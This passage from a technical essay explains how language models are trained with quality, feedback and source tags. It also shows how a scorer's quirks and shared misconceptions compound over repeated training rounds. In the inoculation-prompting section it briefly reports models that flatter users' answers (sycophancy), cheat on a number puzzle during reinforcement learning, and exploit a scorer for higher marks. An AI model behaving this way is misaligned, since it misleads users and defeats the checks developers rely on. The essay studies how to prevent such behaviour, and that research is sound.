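Length may be such a preference. SteerLM's answers averaged 1,906 characters, compared with 1,193 for ChatGPT 3.5, and GPT-4 tends to grade longer answers higher. Twelve human volunteers also preferred SteerLM, by a slightly smaller margin, so GPT-4's bias toward length probably does not explain the whole result. But people may like long answers too, and neither evaluation measured whether the answers were true.

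### HelpSteer and a rating for correctness

Open Assistant has no rating for whether an answer is right, but *HelpSteer* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023) includes one. About 200 paid annotators rated 37,120 answers from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The guidelines define a correct answer as one that contains no mistakes and covers everything the question asked for.

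The researchers then fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on Open Assistant conversations tagged with these five attributes and four of the older ones. When they used the model, they requested the maximum on all five. They tested it on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades answers to two-part questions out of 10, and on TruthfulQA, whose 817 questions target common false beliefs. TruthfulQA suits the question of tags because a model that has learned those beliefs will do badly. The score is the share of probability that a model puts on the true options. The tagged model scored 0.561 on TruthfulQA, against 0.493 for plain fine-tuning on the same conversations and 0.504 for a model trained by reinforcement learning on human preferences.

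The researchers also retrained the model with some of the tags missing.

| Tags in training | MT-Bench | TruthfulQA | Average length of answer (characters) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All nine | 7.54 | 0.561 | 1,193 |
| Without helpfulness | 7.17 | 0.575 | 1,086 |
| Without correctness | 6.92 | 0.547 | 1,175 |
| Without coherence | 7.13 | 0.538 | 1,170 |
| Without complexity | 7.12 | 0.537 | 1,143 |
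| Without verbosity | 7.07 | 0.522 | 1,022 |
| None (plain fine-tuning) | 6.29 | 0.493 | 604 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that each tag contributes to the quality it measures, but their TruthfulQA results fit that conclusion less well. Removing the correctness tag lowered the score by 1.4 points, while removing the verbosity tag lowered it by 4.0 and removing the helpfulness tag raised it by 1.4. They interpret the gain as a sign that optimizing for helpfulness can interfere with correctness. They may be right, but each result appears to come from a single training run, and differences of this size could be chance. The gap between using tags and using none is much larger and harder to attribute to chance.

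### Making the answers match the requested ratings

A student can be trained with a tag in every example and still follow it only loosely. For example, when Dong and colleagues raised SteerLM's toxicity setting from 0 to 9 on questions designed to provoke bad replies, the average toxicity score from an outside classifier rose only from 0.063 to 0.104, out of a maximum of 1. HelpSteer's verbosity setting worked far better, raising the average length from 422 to 1,125 characters.

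Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2*, point out that nothing in the original method forces answers to have the requested attributes. The student learns to predict answers that someone else rated, and nobody checks its own answers against the request. Their correction, SteerLM 2.0, starts from the formula for what an ideal student learns from a score tag, with a requested set of ratings a in place of the single score:

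p(y | x, a) ∝ p(a | x, y) × p(y | x)

The first factor comes from the scorer, and the second comes from a model fine-tuned without tags. The scorer outputs a single number for each attribute, so a Beta distribution (a bell-like curve) around that number is used to give each possible rating a probability.

Training then moves the student toward this ideal. For each of 20,000 questions, the original SteerLM model writes ten answers to the same request, and each answer gets a weight:

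weight = p(a | x, y) × p(y | x) / p(y | x, a) under the original model

Suppose that the original model, asked for top helpfulness, gives answer A 60% of the time and answer B 40%. The untagged model gives each answer half the time, and the scorer estimates the chance of a top rating at 10% for A and 60% for B. The ideal shares are proportional to 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 for A and 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 for B, or 14% and 86%. If the original model writes each answer once, the weights are 0.05 / 0.6 = 0.083 and 0.30 / 0.4 = 0.75, or 10% and 90% of the total. The update compares these shares with the student's current ones, which start at 50% each, and makes A less likely and B more likely.

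SteerLM 2.0 therefore makes a real student match its scorer more closely. If A is true and B is a misconception that the scorer reproduces, the correction pushes the student further toward B.

Two rounds of SteerLM 2.0 raised the MT-Bench score slightly, from 8.17 to 8.28. TruthfulQA stayed at 0.59, and scores on two other tests of helpfulness fell slightly, within the margin of error. The comparison doesn't directly measure how closely the answers matched the requested ratings, which the method was meant to improve.

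The same experiments suggest that a score tag helps more with truth when the training answers vary in quality, since a tag has little to separate when nearly all the answers are good. With a fine-tuning set written mostly by strong language models, the original SteerLM scored 0.592 on TruthfulQA, below the 0.603 of plain fine-tuning. With Open Assistant, where the quality of the answers varies widely, SteerLM scored 0.571 and plain fine-tuning scored 0.514. Wang and colleagues saw the same contrast on MT-Bench and attribute it to the variety in Open Assistant.

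SteerLM also did badly in *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (2024), which reports results for a different version of the method. The dialogue model drifted far from the fine-tuned model it started from and reached a very high perplexity, meaning that its text had become highly improbable. This version obtained both its ratings and its answers differently from the original, so the original may not fail in the same way.

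### Choosing the scale and the unit

With a two-value tag, the developer decides before training which scores count as good. A graded tag leaves that choice to the user, but each value then has fewer examples. In the simple model, a score is quality plus quirk plus noise, with variances of 1, 1 and 0.5. If the good tag covers the better-scoring half of the answers, those answers average 0.5 units of quality. If the top grade covers only the best-scoring tenth, the average is 1.1 units, but the student has a fifth as many examples to learn from. In both cases, the answers average as much quirk as quality.

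Some scorers can't supply a usable scale. A common kind of reward model learns only from comparisons between two answers to the same question. Wang and colleagues explain in *HelpSteer2* that adding the same amount to the scores of all answers to a question leaves these comparisons unchanged, even if the amount differs between questions. Such a scorer might give the two answers to one question 5 and 4, and the two answers to another 1 and 0. With a threshold of 3, both answers to the first question would get the good tag and both answers to the second would get the bad one, so the tag would not help the student choose between answers to either question. A developer could instead rank the answers to each question and use the rank as the tag. SteerLM's scorers avoid the problem by predicting an absolute rating.

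Using several attributes lets a user ask for a correct answer without also asking for a long or entertaining one. But five attributes with five levels each make 3,125 combinations, many of which will be rare or missing in the data. Attributes can also overlap. In the HelpSteer2 ratings, correctness and helpfulness have a correlation of 0.94, so few answers are high on one and low on the other, and the student has little data from which to learn the difference.

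A developer who picks attributes by hand may also pick the wrong ones and have to start training again. Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, avoid this by tagging pretraining text with a vocabulary of 844 features. They extracted the features from the internal activations of an existing language model, and each stands for a recognizable property of a passage. For every segment of 128 tokens, the tag lists some features that are present and some that are absent. Tagging took only 5% to 10% of their computing budget because they reused the same text about ten times. They estimate that with fresh text throughout, tagging would take about half as much computation as pretraining.

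Their main concern is that text can override a tag. A model without a tag guesses from the context what kind of text it is reading:

p(next word | context) = sum over tags of p(next word | context, tag) × p(tag | context)

A few careless sentences in the context can therefore shift the model toward careless writing. A tag tells the model which quality to aim for, so it doesn't have to guess, but a tag in the prompt is still text, and later text can counteract it. Castillo and colleagues instead feed their tags through a separate part of the network that ordinary text can't alter. To test this, they had another language model write additions to the prompt meant to cancel the requested property. Their 3-billion-parameter model kept about 90% of the effect of its tags, while a model of similar size with SteerLM-style tags in its prompt kept 73%. Under stronger attacks, which used optimization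 to choose the added input, their model kept at least 81% and the SteerLM-style model kept 33% to 42%. The requested properties were topics and styles, so the experiment doesn't show whether a tag for truthfulness would be as robust.

Pretraining tags can also record harmfulness. Castillo and colleagues describe a 2025 project by Maini and colleagues that combined harmfulness tags with filtering, rephrased text and examples of refusals. Because the project used all these measures together, one couldn't tell from its overall result alone how much the tags contributed. A developer may not need to tag all the data. Korbak and colleagues mention that Google's PaLM 2 team got good results on toxicity by adding control tokens to only a fraction of the pretraining data.

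Whether to tag whole answers or individual sentences matters particularly for truth. An answer with nine true sentences and one false one may earn a high overall rating, and the student will then learn the false sentence under the high tag. Tagging each sentence would isolate the false one. Korbak and colleagues found that control tokens worked substantially better on sentences and lines than on whole documents, though again the attribute was not truth. But a sentence can be hard to judge alone. "It is therefore the hottest planet" is true or false depending on the sentence before it, and the last line of a calculation may follow correctly from an earlier mistake. A scorer that rates sentences should at least be given the text that precedes them.

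### The scorer's quirks, and whether a verbosity tag removes them

People often rate longer answers higher, sometimes for their useful detail and sometimes just for their length. Wang and colleagues designed HelpSteer partly to address this, arguing that a model can tell length apart from quality if verbosity has its own rating.

The simple model of a score shows when this works. Suppose that the scorer's whole quirk is a liking for length. With no separate tag for length, asking for a score of 3 yields 1.2 units of quality and 1.2 units of extra length. Now add an accurate length tag and ask for a score of 3 at average length. Length can no longer account for any of the score, so all of it comes from quality and noise:

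expected quality = 1 / (1 + 0.5) × 3 = 2

The length tag removes the quirk completely and raises the expected quality from 1.2 to 2, but only because the user holds length at the average. If the user asks for a score of 3 and an answer two units longer than average, length accounts for most of the score, and the expected quality falls to 0.67.

The length tag also removes only the part of the quirk that it measures. If half of the quirk's variance comes from length and half from a preference for a confident tone, asking for a score of 3 at average length yields 1.5 units of quality and 0.75 units of confident tone. None of HelpSteer's five attributes measures confidence. Complexity comes closest, and Wang and colleagues included it partly because people tend to trust experts. When they removed the correctness tag, the model's answers became more complex in style but scored lower on MT-Bench,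 so an answer can sound expert without being right.

The evidence for the verbosity tag is mixed. Removing the tag lowered HelpSteer's scores on both MT-Bench and TruthfulQA, as expected if it helped the student separate content from length. But the researchers had requested maximum verbosity, which in the simple model should have reduced quality. A likely reason is that the rated answers were short, averaging about 500 characters, so more detail often improved them. In HelpSteer2, the answers were three times as long, and a middle verbosity setting worked better than the maximum.

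HelpSteer2's ratings also depend less on length. The correlation between verbosity and helpfulness fell from 0.26 in HelpSteer to 0.06 in HelpSteer2. A developer worried about length can therefore recruit more careful raters as well as add a tag. Raters agreed only moderately about verbosity, but the tag doesn't have to rely on them because a program can count characters.

No such count exists for a false belief the raters share. Tagging it separately would require someone who knows it is false.

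Quality control can make this worse. For HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues collected up to five ratings of each answer and kept the three that agreed most. Their contractor also removed ratings from annotators who often disagreed with the others. Agreement on correctness rose from 0.47 to 0.79, measured by Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. These steps remove careless ratings, which were probably the main problem. But they would also remove the ratings of the only person who knew that a common belief was false, because those ratings look the same as careless ones.

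## Relabeling a model's own outputs with the feedback they received

In most of the methods so far, people or other models wrote the answers that the student trained on. The student can also write them itself, with a scorer's verdict on each answer as the tag. Researchers call this hindsight relabeling, because the tag or instruction describes how an answer turned out. The usual loop has four steps:

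1. The student answers a batch of questions, typically after a tag that requests a good answer.
2. A scorer checks or rates each answer.
3. A program rewrites the tag so that it truly describes the answer. An answer that failed now carries the tag for a bad answer.
4. The student trains on the relabeled answers, and the loop starts again.

SteerLM's optional last step was a single round of this loop.

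### Hindsight Instruction Relabeling

The idea comes from hindsight experience replay, a reinforcement learning method from 2017. When an agent aims for one goal but reaches another, it trains as if it had been aiming for the one it reached. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023) applied this to language models in *The Wisdom of Hindsight Makes Language Models Better Instruction Followers*, calling their method Hindsight Instruction Relabeling (HIR).

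An example question for HIR lists six fruits and three musical instruments in mixed order and asks how many are fruits. The instruction is "Generate a correct answer to this problem", and the right answer is 6. If the student answers 7, training on that answer with the original instruction would teach it that 7 is correct. HIR changes the instruction to "Generate a wrong answer to this problem", so the answer matches the instruction. At test time, the user asks for a correct answer.

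Zhang and colleagues tested HIR on 12 reasoning tasks from BigBench, a large collection of tests for language models. They trained a small model, FLAN-T5-large, on 80% of each task's questions and tested it on the rest. A script compared each final answer with the answer key. To keep the model from ignoring the instruction, they also added a term to the training loss that lowers the probability of an answer under any instruction other than its own. The table gives average accuracy over the 12 tasks.

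| Method | What the model trains on | Average accuracy (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No further training | Nothing | 26.8 |
| PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm | Its own answers, with a reward of 1 or 0 | 34.7 |
| Final-answer reinforcement learning | Its own correct answers only | 56.2 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | The true answers | 64.1 |
| HIR | All its own answers, relabeled | 67.7 |

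The most informative comparison is with final-answer reinforcement learning, which used the same code but discarded the wrong answers. HIR kept them and scored 11.5 points higher on average. More than half of that gain came from two tasks that require tracking who holds which ball after several swaps. On the other ten tasks, the average gain was 6.0 points. HIR also depended on careful tuning. Without a term that keeps the student's answers varied, accuracy on a geometric shapes task fell from 90.3% to 47.2%.

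These results show that a student can learn from its failures when the verdicts are true. The scorer was an answer key, so it had no quirks. If the key had wrongly listed 7 as the answer to the fruit question, HIR would have taught the student that 6 was wrong.

### Chain of Hindsight

In *Chain of Hindsight aligns Language Models with Feedback*, Liu, Sferrazza and Abbeel (2023) put a worse and a better answer in the same training sequence, with a verdict in words before each. A sequence might read "Which planet is hotter, Mercury or Venus? Bad: Mercury. Good: Venus." The student learns to predict both answers but not the verdicts, and it predicts the second answer with the first answer and its verdict in context. Because the two answers are often similar, the student could copy from the first to predict the second. Liu and colleagues hid up to 5% of the earlier tokens to discourage this.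 At test time, the user asks for a good answer.

This format suits scorers that can only compare two answers to the same question, because it requires only the order of the answers, not scores on a common scale.

Liu and colleagues did not run the full loop, however, because the student trained on answers from three existing sets of human comparisons instead of writing its own. They trained 6-billion-parameter models and hired 75 people to compare the results with those of other methods. These included reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a reward model on people's comparisons and then trains the language model to score well on it. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each side won, and the rest were ties.

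| Chain of Hindsight against | Summaries: won | Summaries: lost | Dialogue: won | Dialogue: lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fine-tuning on preferred answers | 44.0 | 28.2 | 39.4 | 19.1 |
| Conditional training with a single tag | 42.3 | 29.6 | 36.8 | 22.1 |
| RLHF | 45.3 | 30.8 | 36.9 | 23.4 |

The raters also judged the summaries' accuracy, meaning whether their statements appeared in the original post. This is the comparison's closest measure of truth. Chain of Hindsight beat RLHF on accuracy by 38.7% to 31.8%, a much narrower lead than on coverage of the post (49.2% to 28.9%). Its accuracy lead over a single tag was wider (38.4% to 26.7%), so showing the model the worse answer first may help with accuracy too.

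Detailed wording in the feedback made little difference. When Liu and colleagues compared their usual detailed feedback with a version that used only a good or bad label, the detailed version won 15% of the comparisons, lost 11% and tied 74%.

### How repeated rounds build up the scorer's quirk

When the student writes the answers, a source tag would read "student" on every example, so it couldn't distinguish one from another. New answers can't introduce more of the labelers' quirks, although the student may already have learned some in earlier training. The only outside judgment comes from the scorer, and the student is exposed to it in every round.

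Suppose a student gives the right answer to a question about a popular misconception 60% of the time, and the scorer shares the misconception. The scorer tags 25% of right answers and 75% of wrong ones as good. If the student writes 100 answers in one round, the scorer tags 15 of the 60 right answers and 30 of the 40 wrong ones as good, so a third of the answers tagged good are right. After training, a user who asks for a good answer gets the right one 33% of the time.

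The next round samples from this worse student. Of 100 new answers, 33 are right, and the same scorer brings the share down to 14%. If each round trains only on new answers, an ideal student after n rounds follows

p(y | x, good) ∝ p₀(y | x) × p(good | x, y)ⁿ

where p₀ is the student before the first round. The scorer's preference enters once per round, so its effect compounds.

The compounding helps on ordinary questions. Suppose the scorer labels 75% of right answers and 25% of wrong answers to these questions as good. Suppose also that 80 of 100 test questions are ordinary and 20 involve misconceptions. The table gives the student's chance of answering correctly when the user asks for a good answer.

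| Rounds completed | Ordinary questions | Misconceptions | All 100 questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 1 | 82% | 33% | 72% |
| 2 | 93% | 14% | 77% |
| 3 | 98% | 5% | 79% |

Overall accuracy rises in every round, so a developer who watches only the average will see steady progress. Repeated verdicts, like many ratings from one scorer, average out random errors but leave the scorer's systematic error. A student that started at 80% accuracy on the misconceptions would fall to 57% after one round and 31% after two, so stopping early can matter.

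HIR adds each round's answers to a growing pool, and keeping the old answers slows the build-up of wrong ones. If the second round trained equally on the answers from both rounds, the share of right answers on the misconceptions would fall to 23% instead of 14%.

### Feedback in words

Quark, a 2022 method by Lu and colleagues, uses scores as the feedback in the loop. It sorts the student's answers into groups by reward, marks each group with its own token, and requests new answers using the best group's token. It is related to return-conditioned reinforcement learning, in which a model learns to act given a target reward. In 2024, *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* introduced ALT, a version that replaces the tokens with words such as "nontoxic" or "very toxic".

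One test used prompts that tend to provoke toxic text and measured the average toxicity of the worst of 25 continuations. GPT-2 large scored 0.527 before feedback training, 0.148 after training with Quark and 0.082 after training with ALT. Google's Perspective API supplied both the training feedback and the final scores. The paper also reports that ALT's toxicity was 62% lower than PPO's, but the PPO figure came from an older version of the API. Rescoring Quark's text with the newer version lowered its toxicity from 0.196 to 0.148, so part of the 62% probably comes from the change of version.

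Its comparison with SteerLM better isolates the effect of the tag's wording. In both conditions, GPT-3.5 Turbo sorted the student's replies into the same four categories. ALT wrote the category as a phrase, such as "Harmless and very helpful", and the SteerLM version wrote it as "harmful:0,helpful:2". With phrases, the number of replies in the best category rose by 49% and the number of harmful replies fell by 50%. With numbers, the student became less harmful partly by becoming less helpful, for example by refusing to answer. Both tags carried the same verdicts, so the phrases' advantage cannot come from separating quality from quirks. A more likely reason is that the student had already learned what "very helpful" meant in earlier training but still had to learn what "helpful:2" meant.

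Open-ended comments could carry more information, but when ALT used GPT-3.5 Turbo to write them about summaries, the student was no better after the loop than before. GPT-3.5 Turbo sometimes made contradictory comments about the same summary, which may explain the failure.

Free-form feedback was more useful with a newer scorer. In *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-7B on its own solutions to math problems, each preceded by a short review from GPT-5-nano, to produce what they call a feedback-conditional policy. Training on one fixed batch raised average accuracy on five math tests from 27.0% to 28.8%. Accuracy rose to 38.7% after repeated rounds in which the model was prompted with a positive review, then trained on its new solutions paired with the reviews they actually received.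 GRPO, a leading reinforcement learning method, reached 38.4% using numerical scores from the same scorer. Luo and colleagues present their method as needing no answer key, but they selected one correct and one incorrect solution to each problem for the first batch.

They then took the model trained on the first batch, asked it for different reviews, and measured its accuracy on MATH500, one of the five math tests.

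| Review requested | Accuracy (%) | Answers containing code (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accurate, clear and concise | 68.5 | 22.7 |
| Correct but verbose | 61.1 | 46.3 |
| Correct and clear, with superfluous code | 53.9 | 74.3 |
| Incoherent and incomplete | 17.1 | 55.6 |

The top three requests all ask for a correct solution and differ mainly in style, yet accuracy falls by almost 15 points between the first and the third. The student linked style to correctness, even though the requests described them separately. Solutions with unnecessary code may have been wrong more often in the training data, or the scorer may have missed more of their errors.

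Luo and colleagues also observed build-up over repeated rounds. Many positive reviews praised conciseness. When they kept requesting answers that would earn such reviews, the answers grew shorter each round and training became unstable. They suggest that short answers earned praise for being concise, and training on that praise made the next answers shorter still. When they removed requests that mentioned length, the answers grew steadily longer, which probably helps with mathematics. They could fix this problem because they could see and name it, but a false belief that the scorer shared would be much harder to notice.

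The two methods reached similar accuracy, but GPT-5-nano gave GRPO's solutions higher scores. Luo and colleagues take this as a sign that their method is less prone to exploiting the scorer. At the least, GRPO's higher scores did not come with more correct answers.

*The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 survey, warns that models may learn to follow critiques even when the critiques are wrong, and it lists feedback-conditional training among the methods with this risk.

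### Describing the defect, then dropping the description

In October 2025, two groups proposed inoculation prompting. The developer adds an instruction that asks for a known defect of the training answers to every training prompt. As in hindsight relabeling, the instruction matches the answer. But one instruction covers the whole dataset, nobody rates individual answers, and the developer removes the instruction when using the model.

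In a simple example from *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on correct answers to math questions, all written in Spanish and in capital letters. Each training prompt began with "You always speak in Spanish." When they removed this sentence and asked other kinds of questions, the model answered in English, often still in capitals, even though Spanish and capitals had always occurred together in training.

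They suggest that training needs to change the model less when the instruction is present. Suppose a model would start an answer in Spanish 1% of the time without the instruction and 90% of the time with it. The training loss for starting in Spanish is −log 0.01 = 4.6 without the instruction and −log 0.9 = 0.1 with it. Training with the instruction should therefore do little to make the model speak Spanish in general.

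Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, ran a test closer to the problem of quirks. They trained Llama 3 8B to rate the sentiment of restaurant reviews from 0 to 4. In the training data, reviews that mentioned ambiance always had a sentiment of 3 or 4, and the others always had 0, 1 or 2. The test data reversed this pattern, so a model that relied on it would do badly. When they added a statement to the training prompt that reviews about ambiance had higher sentiment, the best wording recovered most of the lost accuracy. Prompts about food or shoe size instead of ambiance did much worse. The pattern resembles a labeler's quirk, but Wichers and colleagues created it by selecting reviews, so the individual ratings could still be right.

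They also tried to prevent sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with whatever the user says. They trained a small model on conversations in which the user proposed a correct answer to a math problem and the model praised it. Adding "Behave as if the above solution is correct" to the training prompts made the model less likely to endorse wrong answers later. Changing "Behave" to "Respond" made the instruction much less effective.

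A developer can screen candidate instructions before training by checking how strongly each one brings out the defect in the original model. In four of the settings Wichers and colleagues tested, the strength of this effect correlated with how well the instruction worked, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.90. The check fails if the model doesn't follow the instruction. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) found that prompts often failed to bring out harmful traits, possibly because the original model refused harmful requests.

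Both 2025 papers tested only supervised fine-tuning, and later results are mixed. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two Qwen models trained with an inoculating sentence almost always cheated on a number puzzle when the sentence was present and almost never when it was absent. But *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) cites work in which the method only partly prevented cheating in reinforcement learning. It also cites evidence that any fixed training prompt produces part of the effect, because the model ties what it learns to that prompt. The prompt's content also matters, since unrelated instructions did much worse in tests by Wichers and colleagues. Anthropic has nevertheless used the method to train Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview.

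### When a description works better than a number

Unlike a single score, a description can name a quirk separately from quality, much as a length tag does. It works better than a score when someone knows the quirk and the model understands the words for it. It has no such advantage if nobody knows the quirk, because a scorer who believes Mercury is hotter than Venus will write "accurate and clear" under the wrong answer as readily as "5 out of 5".

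Inoculation prompting takes less labor than scoring because the developer doesn't have to check each answer for the defect. A developer who knows that labeler B judges temperature by distance from the Sun could write "Assume that planets nearer the Sun are hotter" before all of B's answers about planets. Some of those answers would be right, but adding the prompt to them may do little harm. When Wichers and colleagues applied inoculating prompts to data without the defect, they found no significant loss of performance on the tasks, although one model became worse at following instructions.

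The evidence is less clear on how specific the description must be. In the restaurant test, precise descriptions worked better than vague ones. But Tan and colleagues found that the sentence "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced broad misbehavior after training on three datasets, including one about eccentric tastes in art and music. A general sentence such as "You believe common misconceptions" might therefore work against errors that the developer cannot list, but these experiments did not test false beliefs.

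Dropping the description also doesn't erase the defect, since Tan and colleagues could still bring back suppressed traits with other prompts at test time. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) instead labels training examples with the kind of evaluation behind them, so that a user can later use the label to ask for behavior suited to a stricter evaluation. Its two experiments are small proofs of concept.

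A name can sometimes replace a description of the behavior. Tan and colleagues first taught a Qwen model that "Bob" answers in Spanish and "Alice" answers in capitals. They then trained it on answers that were both Spanish and capitalized. Starting the training prompts with "You are Bob" suppressed the Spanish about as well as an explicit instruction to speak Spanish, while "You are Alice" had a weaker effect on the capitals. So a source's name can help separate out its habits if the model has already learned them, though not reliably.

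## Writing a source tag: who or what produced the answer

A source tag doesn't need a scorer, because the developer's records usually contain the name of the person, model or website behind each answer, and a program can copy it into the text. The developer still has to decide which details to copy. One answer might come from labeler 17, a nurse who works for a particular contractor and wrote the answer with help from a particular chatbot, and any of these details could serve as the tag.

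### Early source tags in text generation and translation

In *CTRL*, Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019) trained a language model of 1.63 billion parameters on 140 GB of text and put a code for the source in front of every sequence. Wikipedia, a library of old books, Amazon reviews and individual Reddit forums had codes, and documents from the wider web began with their URLs. Given the opening words "A knife", the model wrote a horror story under the code Horror and a customer's praise with a rating of 4.0 under the code Reviews.

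The same model can work backwards from a text to its likely source. If every source is equally likely beforehand, then

p(source | text) ∝ p(text | source)

The three sources ranked most likely for the sentence "Global warming is a lie." were Reddit forums for unpopular opinions, conspiracy theories and science. The science forum was also in the top three for "Global warming is a real phenomenon." A forum where people argue contains both claims, so its name is weak evidence about which one is right. Keskar and colleagues warn that these rankings do not measure whether a claim is true.

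Researchers in machine translation had tagged sentences by domain since at least 2016, and in 2019 they began to tag machine-made training data. In back-translation, a developer gets more training data for an English-to-German translator by having a machine translate real German sentences into English. Each resulting pair has a flawed English input and a genuine German output. Earlier researchers had found that adding random noise to the machine-made inputs improved the translator. Caswell, Chelba and Grangier (2019), in *Tagged Back-Translation*, argued that the noise helped mainly by indicating which inputs were machine-made. When they put an extra token before those inputs instead, the results were better than with noise for English to Romanian and equally good for English to German.

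The benefit of tagging varies between datasets. *Tag-less Back-Translation* (2019) measured a gain of 1.88 BLEU points over untagged back-translation on English and German. BLEU measures a translation's overlap with a reference translation. On Vietnamese and English, the tagged model scored 0.3 points higher than one version of the untagged model and 0.23 points lower than another.

Researchers also explain the benefit in different ways. *No Language Left Behind* (2022) credits the tag with helping the model recognise noisy data and avoid overfitting to it. *Translationese as a Language in "Multilingual" NMT* (2019) attributes the benefit to a difference in the output sentences. Those in back-translated pairs were originally written in that language, whereas those in ordinary pairs are often translations, which read differently. The tag marks both differences at once. Any source tag stands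 for everything that distinguishes the source, including style, topic and reliability, and the developer doesn't control which of these the student picks up.

### How finely to split the sources

A coarse tag groups together labelers who make different errors. In the example with 100 questions, tagging both the misinformed labeler A and the careless labeler B as "crowd worker" would help the student no more than using no tag.

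A fine-grained tag leaves fewer examples for each source. If a labeler like B has answered only five questions of some kind, there is a 10% chance that most of those answers are wrong, and a student that relied on them alone would then learn the wrong pattern. With 25 answers, the chance falls below 1%. In practice, the student also draws on what it has learned under other tags, which makes up for missing examples but can bring in other labelers' beliefs.

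The best groups therefore consist of labelers who make the same errors. Labelers with the same training, first language or written instructions may share false beliefs, and one tag for the whole group would cover enough examples to isolate those beliefs. Labelers who work for the same contractor may have nothing else in common. If some questions have labels from several people, the developer can look for groups by checking which labelers tend to agree. Labelers A and D, who agreed on every question in the earlier example, could share a tag without any loss.

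The name of a website or model can cover more than one source. A forum's name covers everyone who posts there, and a model's name may cover several versions. Even a single version can make different errors when the prompt changes, so it makes sense to record the version and the prompt even if the tag doesn't include them.

A layered tag, such as "hospital 2, nurse, labeler 17", is a compromise between a broad tag and a specific one. Reddit text in CTRL often had a code for the forum as well as one for Reddit, and a web address similarly contains the site, the section and sometimes the date. With layered tags, the student can learn what nurses' answers have in common from thousands of examples, and what is peculiar to labeler 17 from a few dozen. Leaving the labeler number out of some training examples should also let a user ask for a nurse's answer without choosing a particular nurse.

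If the developer gives nurses all the questions about dosage and pharmacists all the questions about side effects, the tag also identifies the topic, and the student gets no examples of how a nurse would answer a question about side effects. Assigning questions to labelers at random avoids this, but it also means labelers can't answer only the questions they know about.

### Meaningful names or arbitrary codes

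With an arbitrary code such as "source 7", the student can learn about the source only from the tagged examples, but those can be enough. Mallen and colleagues used the names "Alice" and "Bob", which did not indicate who was reliable, and all their models still learned to answer differently under each name.

A meaningful name lets the student use what it already knows. Keskar and colleagues made up CNN web addresses for a story about a US president meeting a British prime minister, changing only the year. The model wrote about George W. Bush for 2007, Barack Obama for 2014 and Donald Trump for 2018. It had learned what the parts of an address mean and could combine them in new ways, which it could not have done if each page had carried a random number.

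The drawback is that the name's reputation may not fit the data. If only a few of a careless labeler's answers are tagged "astronomer", the student may rely on its existing associations with astronomers and learn little from those answers. This could make the student's answers better or worse, but the tag would no longer describe the source. Real people's names also raise a privacy problem, since anyone with access to the student could ask it what a particular worker believes. A role followed by a code avoids this problem and still gives the student some information about the source.

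How a labeler's ID enters the model can matter more than what the ID is. *You Are What You Annotate* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared two ways of telling a model who had labeled a text. Pasting the labeler's ID into the text lowered accuracy. On a dataset of emotions in Reddit comments, the accuracy of one of the six models tested fell from 63.0% to 60.9%. Giving each labeler a learned vector instead raised it to 70.0%. Labelers in this dataset had rated more than 2,000 comments each on average, so a lack of examples probably doesn't explain why the pasted IDs failed. They may have failed because the model splits a number such as 171 into pieces that also occur in other labelers' IDs. A developer could avoid this by adding one token to the vocabulary for each labeler, because the model learns a separate vector for every token.

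Deng and colleagues found gains of 4% to 17% on four datasets, including two where labelers had rated an average of only 24 and 41 examples. But they scored the model on how well it predicted each labeler's own labels, so a model that perfectly reproduced each labeler's quirks would get a perfect score.

### OpenChat: one tag for GPT-4 and another for GPT-3.5

The best-known use of source tags in fine-tuning, *OpenChat* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2023), is now dated, but its ablations are still informative. The team started with about 70,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had shared online. GPT-4 had written the replies in about 6,000 of them, and the weaker GPT-3.5 in the other 64,000. The team fine-tuned Llama 2 13B on all of them, using a template that began every turn with "GPT4" for the first group and "GPT3" for the second. They gave each GPT-4 conversation a weight of 1 in the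 training loss and each GPT-3.5 conversation a weight of 0.1. At test time they always used the GPT-4 template.

They then removed parts of the method. The table gives the average win rate over three benchmarks, in which GPT-4 compared each model's answers with those of an older OpenAI model.

| Training | Source templates | Weight of GPT-3.5 data | Average win rate (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
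| Full method | Yes | 0.1 | 77.3 |
| Without weights | Yes | 1 | 74.0 |
| Without source templates | No | 0.1 | 60.5 |
| Plain fine-tuning | No | 1 | 52.7 |
| GPT-4 data only | No | Not used | 64.5 |
| GPT-3.5 data only | No | 1 | 42.8 |

(The figure for GPT-4 data only appears to be a slip, since the three win rates behind it average 67.9. The ranking is the same with either number.)

Source tags alone raised the win rate by 21.3 points over plain fine-tuning, and weights alone raised it by 7.8. Compared with training on the GPT-4 conversations alone, adding the weaker GPT-3.5 conversations improved the student when the data was tagged by source but made it worse when the data was untagged.

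The weights add little once the tags are in place, and the method's own mathematics explains why. Wang and colleagues derive it from reinforcement learning, with a fixed reward for each source. The ideal student under their objective is

p(y | x, source) ∝ p_data(y | x, source) × exp(reward of the source / β)

where p_data is the distribution of answers in the training data and β is a constant that controls how strongly the reward counts. The reward is the same for every answer from a given source, so the last factor cancels when the probabilities are made to sum to 1. What remains is p_data(y | x, source), which is exactly what ordinary conditional training teaches. The weights can only affect how a real student, with limited capacity and training time, divides its effort between the sources.

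Without tags, the weights change the blend. If the conversations are about equally long, GPT-4 supplies 6,000 / 70,000 = 9% of an unweighted blend. With weights of 1 for GPT-4 and 0.1 for GPT-3.5, the weighted totals are 6,000 and 6,400, so GPT-4's share rises to 48%. The student moves toward GPT-4, but over half of what it learns still comes from GPT-3.5.

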